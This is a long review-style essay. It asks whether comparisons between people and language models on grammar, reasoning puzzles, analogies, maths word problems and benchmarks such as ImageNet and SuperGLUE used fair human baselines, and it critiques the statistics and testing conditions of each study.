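They then looked for the same weakness in 61 Italian psychology students. They told the students that some sentences would contain mistakes, and gave each student 40 practice sentences at the start of each of two 45-minute sessions. Each student then judged 540 sentences, which appeared one word at a time, two words a second. After every answer the screen showed "Bravo!" or "Peccato..." ("Too bad..."). Both the students and the model made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, even though the outer verb is further from its subject. The students, unlike the model, stayed above chance on the hardest inner verbs, though only marginally (p = 0.028).

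Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues then tested Transformers, the design behind current language models, in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021). Four sizes of GPT-2 made almost no errors on the inner verb in "The keys that the man holds are". When the researchers added "near the cabinet", the models' accuracy fell below chance. The published version, *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (2022), found a similar drop in two Transformers of another kind.

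The three nouns can be singular or plural in eight combinations, and the GPT-2 models fell below chance on only one, plural–singular–plural. They stayed above chance on the outer verb throughout.

The comparison with people was also looser than the titles suggest. The human scores came from the earlier experiment, so the students were tested in Italian and GPT-2 in English. The scoring also differed, since a model made an error when it gave the wrong verb form a higher probability than the right one, whereas a student made an error by overlooking a wrong verb in a finished sentence. False alarms didn't count towards the students' measure, so a student who reported a mistake in every sentence would have had a perfect score on it.

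### Two examples in place of training

Andrew Lampinen's reply, *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2022), addressed the unequal preparation. He gave Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind, a few example sentences before each test sentence. Lappin (2026) describes the results in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*. With two examples, the version with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. The version with 70 billion parameters beat people on almost every structure. Eight examples improved both versions significantly. Lampinen noted that his two-example prompt contained less information than the students' instructions.

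GPT-2 scored below chance on the hardest sentences without examples, while Chinchilla performed at human level or better when given examples. The change of model probably accounts for some of the improvement, since the largest GPT-2 has only 1.5 billion parameters. But size can't be the whole explanation. Millière points out that GPT-3, which is larger than either Chinchilla model, also failed to beat chance on the long nested sentences in a public benchmark.

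Two sentences are too few to teach anyone English agreement. They plausibly help because a language model predicts what writers would put next, and writers often get these verbs wrong. A couple of correct nested sentences make it more likely that the rest of the text is careful too. The examples may instead have given away a trick for passing this particular test, but the students had hundreds of sentences, with feedback, in which to find tricks of their own.

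Lampinen also reanalysed the students' answers and, according to Millière, found that even after the practice block they seemed to perform near chance the first few times they met the difficult structures. They could just about handle the hardest sentences after further practice, so their above-chance average included learning during the experiment. Treating that average as what people can do unprepared exaggerates human ability, the error Buckner calls anthropofabulation.

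### Asking for a judgment or reading the probabilities

A second dispute began in 2023, when Dentella, Günther and Leivada repeatedly asked three models from the GPT-3 family whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. People did better than the models, which often answered wrongly, said "yes" too readily and changed their answers when asked again.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that the question tests more than grammar, because a model also has to know what "grammatically correct" means. They measured probabilities instead. For each sentence they wrote a partner that differed only in the grammatical feature under test, which linguists call a minimal pair. A model passes if

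log *P*(grammatical sentence) > log *P*(ungrammatical sentence)

The models scored at or near the maximum on everything except centre embedding, the kind of nesting described above. The ungrammatical centre-embedded sentences lacked a verb. For example, "The shirt that the seamstress who the officer investigated needed to be cleaned" has no verb for what the seamstress did to the shirt. Many readers don't notice the missing verb, and the people in Dentella's study judged only 47.1% of these sentences correctly.

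The models were scored by comparing two versions of a sentence, while people saw one sentence at a time, so near-perfect scores on minimal pairs don't show that the models beat people. There is better evidence that the models resemble people. The less probable a sentence was relative to its partner, the fewer people accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for two of the GPT-3 models. Differences in probability accounted for roughly half of the variation in people's answers.

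Hu and colleagues also found problems with the answer key. It marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted it. Some accepted "themselves" for one person, as many English speakers do. If these answers count as errors, the score measures agreement with the researchers as much as knowledge of English.

Their last check bears most directly on the level claim. In the original study, people pressed one of two keys, while the models answered in their own words. Hu and colleagues gave the models the same question and the same two permitted answers as people. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in all but one model. Two older GPT-3 models still performed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people, even when graded with the disputed answer key.

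Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024), in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, then tested GPT-4 themselves on 40 of the sentences, ten times each. GPT-4 answered correctly 80.3% of the time and people 76.1%. GPT-4 was right on 93.5% of the grammatical sentences, which implies about 67% on the ungrammatical ones, where people did better. It also changed its answer between repetitions more often than people did, 12.5% of the time against 9.6%.

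Dentella and colleagues concluded that larger models still don't comprehend language on a par with humans. A three-point difference in wavering is weak evidence for that. GPT-4 and people didn't clearly differ on the study's other measure of stability, the number of minority answers per sentence, or in accuracy when only the most frequent answer to each sentence counted. Chatbots at their default settings also choose words partly at random, which by itself produces some wavering. GPT-4's bias towards accepting ungrammatical sentences is a more interesting difference, and it does count against the claim that GPT-4 judges grammar as people do.

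### Should a humanlike system pass every human test?

Dentella and colleagues see a paradox in their critics' position. The critics call models humanlike but reject a standard human test in favour of probabilities, which nobody can measure directly in people. Dentella and colleagues argue that if models are humanlike, tests that work for people should work for models too, "leaving physiological constraints aside".

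The objection works against the claim that a model handles language just as an adult does, since the model fails at something adults do easily. But failing a test designed for adults doesn't show that a model lacks grammar. A three-year-old who talks in good sentences would probably struggle with the question "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?", and nobody would conclude that the child's language isn't human. Dentella and colleagues attribute people's errors to tiredness, distraction and limited memory, but they don't make similar allowances for models because, they argue, there is no clear theory of what limits a model. The lack of a theory is a reason to look for those limits, as Lampinen did by changing the prompt.

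Their better argument is that a low probability isn't a judgment that a sentence is wrong, because a correct sentence about something bizarre can be less probable than a common mistake. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) agrees that probability doesn't separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in general, since it depends on meaning as well as form. But if a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one carry the same message, the difference in their probabilities depends mainly on how likely the error is. Truly minimal pairs therefore avoid most of the problem.

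Later work suggests that neither method is always fairer. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested seventeen models on where emphasis belongs in a sentence. A speaker asked "Who did Phil give a book to?" can answer "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" but not "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator". Every model beat chance when measured by probabilities, but the small ones did badly when asked to choose the better sentence. In some of the larger models, asking worked much better than reading probabilities. Pasternak suspects that models rarely produce capitals or italics for emphasis unprompted, which makes the probabilities of both sentences less informative. When he replaced the usual markers with random symbols, as in "$:#book#:$", the probability method lost proportionally more accuracy than asking did, as this explanation predicts.

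### A lifetime of speech and a training corpus

Instructions and practice are fairly easy to match, but earlier exposure to language is harder. Lakretz and colleagues defended their comparison by noting that their Italian model had trained on about 80 million words, whereas children hear fewer than 30 million in their first three years. But the students they tested were 23 on average, and at the same rate would have heard up to 230 million words, not counting anything they had read. Google's chatbot Bard, which Dentella and colleagues also tested, had trained on 1.5 trillion words, some 6,500 times as many.

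Whether the amount of training text matters depends on the claim. A researcher who wants to know whether GPT-4 judges sentences more accurately than people can ignore how either of them learned. For claims about how people acquire language, the amount matters a great deal, and it is sensible to train models on roughly what a child hears. Millière reviews evidence that models can learn a good deal of syntax even then. Dentella and colleagues want the amounts matched before anyone treats models as theories of human language, which is reasonable for that purpose.

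The kind of experience differs as well. Dentella and colleagues argue that models have an advantage because people label some of their outputs as bad during training, while children mostly hear correct speech. Part of their evidence is ChatGPT's own description of its training, which is a poor source because a chatbot's account can be fluent whether or not it is accurate. Students have years of practice at following instructions and taking tests. A model trained only to predict text lacks this practice, so giving it the same instructions, or none, doesn't put it in the same position as the students. Giving the model a few examples is a rough way to make up for this.

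### Later models and hurried readers

By 2025 the strongest models no longer needed the allowance. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) gave people and 31 models the same comprehension questions about seven kinds of difficult sentence. These are the scores for three OpenAI models that used little or no step-by-step reasoning.

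| Kind of sentence | People | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly nested clauses | 32.3% | 90% | 98% | 98% |
| Two easily confused nouns | 36.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stacked negations | 28.0% | 63% | 64% | 83% |
| Misleading openings (average of four kinds) | 25.8% | 59.0% | 66.5% | 46.8% |

With more reasoning, GPT-5 averaged 88.9% across all seven kinds, while people averaged 28.3%.

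This time the conditions favoured the models. Each person saw a single test sentence, one word every half second, after two practice items. They then had five seconds to answer, and running out of time counted as an error. The models' prompts contained the whole sentence and worked examples, though none of the examples had the difficult structures. The models did far better than people who read the sentence once at speed, but people with a printed sentence and a minute to think would surely score higher than 32%.

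Some of the human errors are also debatable. After "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the correct answer to whether the man hunted the deer is no, because the sentence doesn't say what he hunted. Only 13.3% of answers to questions of this kind were right, far below the 50% that guessing would give. Most people evidently drew the natural conclusion that he hunted the deer. They did better on plainer versions of the difficult sentences, so the wording caused some of the errors. But a "no" here may reflect literal reading more than a better grasp of grammar.

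Unlike people, the strongest models did about equally well on the difficult and the plain versions. They had become less humanlike in this respect as they improved. A likely reason, which Lappin reports from Oh and Linzen, is that a model has perfect access to all the earlier text, while a person's memory of the first noun fades as more nouns arrive.

Some models in 2025 still became less accurate as clauses were nested more deeply. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, nested up to six clauses inside a sentence and asked who did what to whom, and what led to what. Without extended reasoning, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from about 80% with one nested clause to between 24% and 52% with six. Extended reasoning raised their accuracy. The models also relied more on plausibility as the nesting deepened, doing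 worse on unlikely events such as a mailman seating a waiter. Madhusudan and colleagues contrast this with people, for whom plausibility helped at some depths and hurt at others. But they tested only 24 volunteers on eight sentences, with three volunteers per sentence, so this pattern could easily be noise. None of the volunteers saw a sentence with more than four nested clauses.

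## Reasoning: logic puzzles, analogies and long solutions

Since the 1960s, psychologists have given people the same reasoning problems in different wordings and found that the wording greatly affects how well people do. A language model may also solve a problem in one wording and fail it in another. Critics often take this as evidence that models can't really reason, because they assume that a real reasoner would apply the same logical rule whatever the problem was about.

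### Cards and syllogisms

The best-known of these problems is the selection task, which Peter Wason devised in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The sides facing up show A, K, 4 and 7. The experimenter says that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other, and asks which cards you must turn over to check whether this is true.

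The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 doesn't matter, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers too. According to *Tversky and Kahneman’s Cognitive Illusions*, only 5 of the first 128 students Wason asked got this right, or about 4%. The most common answer was A and 4, which 46% chose, and another 33% chose only A.

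Many more people succeed when the rule is familiar. Suppose the cards stand for customers in a bar, the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Most of us would intuitively check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, whose cards correspond to A and 7. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) points out that the improvement depends on the rule, and that several studies found poor results even with plausible rules. Training helps with the abstract version, but mathematics students and academic mathematicians still got it right less than half the time.

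People also let their beliefs affect how they judge arguments. For example, many people call this argument valid: every student reads, and some readers write essays, so some students write essays. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the readers who write essays might all be non-students. People are much less likely to call the argument valid if "write essays" is replaced with "are professors", although its form is the same.

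Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, measured this bias and found it stronger for invalid arguments than for valid ones. According to Futility Closet's *Logic and Belief* (2015), 92% of people accepted an argument with a believable conclusion, whether or not it was valid. When the conclusion was unbelievable, 46% accepted a valid argument and 8% an invalid one. A researcher who tested people only on invalid arguments could therefore find them 92% accurate by choosing unbelievable conclusions, or 8% accurate by choosing believable ones.

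### The same puzzles for people and models

Andrew Lampinen, who had also questioned the human baseline for nested clauses, worked with colleagues to test whether language models share these habits. They wrote new problems that the models couldn't have memorised, and gave them to Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and three versions of Google's PaLM 2. They also recruited 625 people in the UK, and later another 360. Each person got one question from each of three tasks, with nearly the same instructions as the models.

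The easiest task was to complete a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…". People and models were nearly always right, even when the premise was absurd.

In the second task, judging syllogisms, both groups did better when logic and belief led to the same answer. Regression results in the preprint, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), imply the following accuracies for three of the models. Guessing would score 50%.

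| Model | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 75% | 44% |
| PaLM 2-M | 85% | 27% |
| Flan-PaLM 2 | 92% | 50% |

We would expect PaLM 2-M's 27% from a system that mostly answers according to whether the conclusion is true. According to Evans's figures, people do much the same when the conclusion is believable.

Similar average scores aren't enough to show that models resemble people, but Lampinen and colleagues also compared results on individual problems. The models tended to fail the syllogisms that people failed more often, even among problems of the same type. They were also less confident on problems that people took longer to answer. This is decent evidence that people and models find the same arguments difficult, though it doesn't show that they work through them in the same way.

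The resemblance was weaker on the third task, Wason's. Everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so that people and models answered in the same format. There are six possible pairs, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The preprint's regressions imply roughly these scores for people.

| People | Arbitrary rule | Realistic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Answered within 80 seconds | 8% | 12% |
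| Took longer than 80 seconds | 16% | 38% |

Most participants did worse than chance because they kept choosing the two cards that the rule mentions. Lampinen and colleagues offered the second group an extra 50p for a correct answer, but this made no clear difference.

The larger models generally beat people on this task. Like people, they did better on realistic rules, but they made different mistakes. They chose the two cards mentioned in the rule less often than people did, and more often chose a card that didn't meet the rule's "if" condition, like the K. The rules that were hard for people weren't reliably hard for the models.

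Some of these details depend on how the researchers scored the models. In the main analysis, they corrected each answer's probability for how likely the model was to give that answer anyway. Without the correction, some models' errors looked more human, and PaLM 2-L scored over 75% even on arbitrary and nonsense rules. So it is less certain that models make unusual errors on the card task than that they outscored this group of people.

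The human result also depends on who was tested. The participants were online workers paid £2.50 for a task that most finished in under ten minutes, and the few who spent longer on the cards did better. A strong model also improved on the arbitrary rules when its prompt showed it how to reason step by step before answering. Quick answers are therefore not a good guide to the best that people or models can do.

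Lampinen and colleagues suggest two reasons why models might share people's bias. Models may copy bad inferences from the text people write, or they may develop the same habit independently because the believable conclusion is usually right in ordinary life and text. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and they propose changing the training data to test this.

### Asking the same person twice

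Another common complaint is that models contradict themselves when someone repeats a question. People do this too. In *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, about sixty people judged in two separate sessions whether various things belonged to a category. They changed 16% of their answers about ordinary categories, such as tools, and 19% of their answers about categories made up for a particular purpose. Only eight of the 132 items, including whether a trout is a fish, got the same answer both times from everyone.

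Whether something counts as a tool can be a matter of taste, so changing your mind about it isn't much of a failure. Some evidence also comes from a task with right answers. *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task* describes an experiment on working out what a speaker means, in which participants saw one of the problems again at the end and explained how they had solved it. In the simple version, 21 of the 53 people who had been guessing changed their answer, as did 10 of the 88 who explained the correct reasoning. All ten in the second group went from the wrong answer to the right one, so they had probably learned something in between.

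Trouche and colleagues had people write arguments for their answers to reasoning problems and then evaluate arguments presented as other people's. One of these was really the participant's own. Among those who didn't notice, more than half rejected it. According to Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, about half of the participants did notice, and these tended to be the people who had done well on the logic problems, so the result describes the less careful half of the sample.

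None of these percentages can serve as a baseline for a chatbot, because nobody gave a chatbot the same questions in the same way. *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments* also warns that people who answer the same question repeatedly may feel obliged to stick to their first answer, which would hide some inconsistency. A chatbot in a new conversation has no earlier answer to repeat. The grammar study is still the closest to a fair comparison, and there GPT-4 was slightly less consistent than people on the same sentences. But an argument that a model can't be reasoning because it sometimes contradicts itself would apply to most people too.

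### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

So far the human results have mostly helped the models. In a dispute over analogies, they did the opposite.

If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? Most people say *i j k m*. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave many such puzzles to GPT-3 and 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The students' scores varied widely, but GPT-3 beat their average on most types of puzzle. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had an emergent ability to reason by analogy, meaning one that nobody had specifically trained it for.

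The alphabet appears in order all over the internet, so GPT-3 might have relied on having seen *i j k l m* many times. Hodel and West's *Response* (2023) tested this with an invented alphabet that began *x y l k w b f* and appeared in full at the top of each problem. Someone who understands the analogy only has to look up the next letter in the new order. GPT-3 did worse with the invented alphabet.

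GPT-3's difficulty with a shuffled alphabet would be easier to excuse if people were confused by it too. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested whether they were in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by giving altered problems to 263 people online. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. Each person worked on 14 problems for about 20 to 30 minutes and received the $7 payment only if they passed the attention checks.

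Some problems also required "generalizations", for example when the target had its letters in reverse order or an *x* after every letter. The percentages below combine results for the ordinary and altered alphabets.

| Generalizations | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
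| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet. The models did much worse as the alphabet became less familiar, and they did worst with symbols. The near tie between people and GPT-3 on problems with one generalization is misleading because people's average includes the symbol problems and GPT-3's doesn't.

People failed about three quarters of the hardest problems, and their scores also dropped when a problem combined symbols with a generalization. If Lewis and Mitchell had used only the hard problems, people and models would both have done badly, and the difference in robustness would have mostly disappeared.

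Lewis and Mitchell got an even clearer result with digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids of numbers with one entry missing. Webb's team invented these puzzles for their 2023 study and always put the blank in the bottom right corner. Lewis and Mitchell gave 301 people and two models the original version, a version with the blank in a random place, and a version with symbols instead of digits.

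| Version | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.5% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| Blank in a random place | 77.1% | 48.0% | 47.7% |
| Symbols instead of digits | 70.4% | 79.0% | 79.2% |

Both models beat people by about ten points on the original puzzles but trailed them by about thirty when the blank was moved. GPT-4 evidently understood the new layout, because it could locate the blank in all nine positions on a simple grid. Its high score on the original version depended on the blank's position, yet moving the blank made no difference to people's scores, or at least didn't lower them.

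Lewis and Mitchell found a similar weakness in Webb's data on story analogies, where the task is to say which of two stories better matches a third. GPT-4 was right about 16 of 18 stories when the correct choice came first and 11 of 18 when it came second. In Lewis and Mitchell's own experiment, the order didn't affect people's answers.

### Did the models fail at analogy or at counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled alphabet tests something besides analogy. They argued that a model has to work out each letter's position in a list to solve these problems, and language models were known to be bad at counting. They let GPT-4 write and run code, which it mostly used to look up positions, and recruited new groups of 99 and 97 people.

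GPT-4 with code solved 40 of 60 problems in which the letters move one place along the shuffled alphabet, and 30 of 60 in which they move two places. Its overall performance did not differ significantly from people's (p = 0.496), while GPT-4 without code did significantly worse than people. Of the 50 errors GPT-4 made with code, 23 followed a simpler rule that also fitted the example. In one problem, *x k l y w* became *x y l k w*. The intended rule was to sort the letters into the order of the shuffled alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. Lewis and Mitchell had found that 39% of people's errors were of this kind, similar to GPT-4's 46%.

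People could look at the printed alphabet and count along it, so letting the model use code may be fair, even though people didn't have that tool. Code may just make up for a difference in how people and the model take in a list, like the differences Firestone wants testers to correct for.

A bigger problem is that Webb and colleagues changed more than one thing. They told GPT-4 without code to give only the answer, while GPT-4 with code was free to reason at length first, and usually did. Some of its improvement may have come from this extra reasoning rather than from the code. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that the models could usually name the next letter in an invented alphabet when asked directly, which is the only lookup that many of the one-place problems require.

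There is still some evidence for the counting explanation. GPT-4 failed nine of the ten problems in which it had to extend a sequence by a letter two places along. In those nine, it didn't use code to measure the gap and wrongly assumed the gap was one place. On the tenth, it used code and got the right answer.

The 2023 claim needs narrowing. GPT-3 beat a group of students on puzzles in a familiar format, but neither it nor GPT-4 could match people on simple puzzles in an unfamiliar format when the models had to answer immediately. GPT-4 could match people when it had time to reason and a tool for counting. We know this because three research teams tested people as well as models. Webb and colleagues don't claim that people solve the puzzles the way GPT-4 does, since people don't need to write code to count.

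### School maths with new numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a public collection of school maths questions, into templates so that the names and numbers could vary. Some versions also included an irrelevant remark, such as that five of the apples in a counting problem were smaller than the rest. The models' scores fell, and the paper made the broader argument that the models were imitating reasoning from their training data and not truly reasoning.

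Gemma-7b, a small open model from Google, had one of the largest falls. It scored 50.0% on the original problems, 25.6% with new names and numbers, and 8.7% with irrelevant remarks. But when *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reproduced the experiment, Gemma-7b scored 48.0% on the original problems and 47.7% on the altered ones. The 25.6% may be a copying mistake, because the 2024 paper gives exactly the same score and margin for the chatbot version of Gemma-7b.

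Some models still showed the drop. The fifteen open models that the reproduction lists beside the original results all scored lower on the altered problems both times, by an average of 7.7 points in 2024 and 5.4 points in the new test. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, fell further in the reproduction (from 60.0% to 39.7%) than in the original. But a difference of a few points for a single model means little, since a score near 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of 5 points.

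*GSM-Symbolic* compared the models with their own earlier scores and didn't test any people. No later study seems to have given people the same problems. The models' scores fell by about five points, which may be because they had partly memorised the original problems or because the new numbers make the sums harder. If people who had never seen either version also lost five points, harder sums would be enough to explain the fall, but if they lost nothing, memorisation would be much more likely.

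A human baseline matters even more for the irrelevant remarks. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separated the effect of a misleading remark from the effect of extra text. Filler without digits had no detectable effect on the models' accuracy. Filler with numbers lowered accuracy by 6.7 points when the models answered directly and by 5.2 points when they reasoned step by step. Misleading remarks lowered it by roughly 10 points in both cases. The models evidently tend to use whatever numbers appear in a problem.

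School pupils might well subtract the five small apples too, because the numbers in a textbook problem are nearly always meant to be used. A reader may assume that the writer mentioned something for a reason, as with the false label on the transparent popcorn bag. Until someone tests how many people would subtract the apples, the drop shows that the models are easy to mislead, but not that they are easier to mislead than people.

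### A thousand moves without a mistake

Apple's second paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), tested "reasoning models" on puzzles that the researchers could make progressively longer. These models write out a long chain of steps before answering. The best known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks on one of them, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

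To move *N* disks, you first move the top *N* − 1 out of the way, then move the largest, then move the other *N* − 1 on top of it. If *M*(*N*) is the number of moves, then

*M*(*N*) = 2*M*(*N* − 1) + 1 = 2^*N* − 1

Three disks take 7 moves and ten disks take 1,023.

The paper tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, among others, 25 times on each size of puzzle. According to the summary in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the reasoning models managed the early moves but deteriorated sharply beyond about eight disks, where they broke the rules or repeated earlier positions. They also wrote less on the puzzles that were too hard for them. The original paper took the collapse as a sign that their reasoning was partly an illusion.

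A sharp collapse can happen without a sudden loss of ability. Suppose a solver gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. The chance of a perfect solution with *n* moves is then *pⁿ*.

| Disks | Moves | Perfect solutions if 99% of moves are right | If 99.9% are right | If 99.99% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
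| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Almost never | 1.7% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Almost never | Almost never | 4% |

A solver with 99.9% accuracy per move completes the ten-disk puzzle without error only about 36% of the time, and the twelve-disk puzzle hardly ever. Judged only by its share of perfect solutions, it would look capable up to eight disks and hopeless at twelve, even though its accuracy per move hadn't changed.

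This calculation is probably too simple for the real models. Their mistakes may well come in clusters, since one wrong position leads to another. The calculation also doesn't explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles, because a solver that made only occasional mistakes would keep going. So some of the failure may have been a real inability to continue a long procedure, or a learned tendency to avoid producing thousands of lines of output.

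The length limit explains some of the failures but not all. Each model could write at most about 64,000 tokens. If a move takes ten tokens, a fifteen-disk solution would need more than 300,000 tokens, too many to fit, but a ten-disk solution would need only about 10,000.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that the test confused solving the puzzle with writing out the solution. In a preliminary test, it asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 for a short program that would print the moves for a fifteen-disk Tower of Hanoi. The models nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that they knew the method or could at least reproduce it, but it is weaker evidence of reasoning, because such a program is a standard exercise in programming textbooks.

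Apple's researchers didn't test people on these puzzles, and nobody seems to have done so since under the same conditions. The models had to list their moves in text, so in a fair test people would have to write theirs out too, without physical disks to show them the current position at every step. At five seconds a move, ten disks would take about 85 minutes and fifteen disks about 45 hours. Few people would get through the 1,023 moves for ten disks without a mistake, and some would surely stop and say that the rest follows the same pattern. Nobody would infer that those people can't reason, although we might say that they are bad at long, dull tasks.

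A machine ought to be good at long, dull tasks, so the 2025 failures were a fair warning to anyone planning to let these models carry out thousands of steps unsupervised. That warning doesn't depend on a human baseline, but it needs to be based on current models, and the ones in both Apple papers are now several generations old. Since then, AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which takes long arguments in which every step has to be right. The old scores are still useful as a record of what those models did in 2024 and 2025, but they no longer support a general claim that language models can't reason.

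## Benchmarks: human scores that were thin, estimated or never taken

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, which lets developers compare AI systems by a single score. Apple's researchers gave no human score for their puzzles, but most well-known benchmarks have one, and people tend to call a system that exceeds it superhuman. The human score often comes from a handful of people or from an estimate.

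### One student and 1,500 photographs

From 2010 to 2017, research groups competed every year to sort photographs from ImageNet into 1,000 categories. A system could name five categories for each photograph, and it made an error if none of the five matched the answer key. The best system of 2014, Google's GoogLeNet, had an error rate of 6.7%.

The famous human error rate on ImageNet, 5.1%, comes from one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford. He practised on 500 photographs and labelled 1,500 others. Russakovsky and colleagues published his result in 2015 in their account of the contest, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. A second annotator practised on 100 photographs, labelled 258 and got 12.0% of them wrong.

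In February 2015, Microsoft researchers reported an error rate of 4.94% and announced in their paper's title that they had surpassed human-level performance. With 1,500 photographs, the 95% interval around Karpathy's error rate extends about 1.1 points either way, so a lead of 0.16 points meant very little. That interval accounts only for the choice of photographs, and choosing a different person could have shifted the date when a system first beat the human score by years. If the second annotator had set the standard, the best system of 2013, with an error rate of 11.7%, would already have counted as superhuman.

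The categories also include more than a hundred dog breeds, which most people can't tell apart even with good eyesight. Karpathy's practice included learning these breeds, so his 5.1% error rate doesn't represent how an ordinary person would score.

Shankar and colleagues made a much more careful comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), spending a year on it and training five people. Many photographs show several things, such as a keyboard and a screen on a desk, but the original key accepts only one. The team therefore first went through 40,000 images and recorded every correct label. Under this fairer scoring, only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five people. On the 590 categories that are objects, people still beat the best model by 4 points, and by 10 points on a newly collected set of photographs. Every model did worse on the new photographs than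 on the old ones, while the people did equally well on both.

The 2015 announcement was probably about five years early, at least if we compare machines with trained people. Shankar and colleagues tested only five people, but they could see how much the five differed.

### A hundred questions and a vote

Human scores on language benchmarks came from more people, but the conditions varied from task to task. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined these scores in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* ("NLU" is natural-language understanding). On the public leaderboard of SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tasks, the human baseline had fallen to eighth place. It was 23rd on the older GLUE and 30th on SQuAD2.0, a test of finding answers in Wikipedia articles.

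The best systems beat people on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks. These are six of the ten, each with the highest score among the five leading systems.

| Task | How the human score was made | People | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a passage | Majority vote of five people on 100 questions | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| MultiRC: questions that draw on several sentences | Majority vote of four people on all 166 test items | 81.8 | 89.6 |
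| ReCoRD: filling gaps in news summaries | 2,257 online workers | 91.7 | 96.4 |
| RTE: whether one sentence follows from another | Majority vote of five people on 500 questions | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| WiC: whether a word means the same in two sentences | Average of four people's separate scores | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| COPA: choosing the likelier cause or effect | Majority vote of five people on 100 questions | 100.0 | 99.4 |

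The systems answered every test question, while on most tasks people answered only a sample. For BoolQ the sample was 100 questions, or 3% of the test. A score of 89% on 100 questions has a 95% interval of about 6 points either way, so the best system's lead of 3.4 points could easily be luck. The human lead on COPA could easily be luck too, because someone who gets 97% of such questions right in the long run has about a 5% chance of answering 100 in a row correctly.

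Voting is a larger problem. Suppose five people each have an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, and their errors are unrelated. The chance that at least three of them are right is

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 94%

A panel can therefore score 94% when nobody on it would score more than about 80% alone. Real people tend to stumble on the same questions, which makes the gain smaller, but the human scores for BoolQ and RTE are still scores of committees. WiC is the exception in the table, and there the average individual beat every system. A vote would probably have widened that lead. (The choice between a person and a panel matters again for ARC, a set of visual puzzles.)

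Recruitment raised human scores on some tasks and lowered them on others. For six of the tasks, SuperGLUE paid workers $23.75 an hour, gave them 30 practice examples per task, and kept only those who did at least as well as the median worker, which should produce a higher score than the average person's. On ReCoRD, where people trailed by nearly five points, the average pay was $3.60 an hour. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay explains part of the gap, which seems likely, although nobody has repeated the task with better pay.

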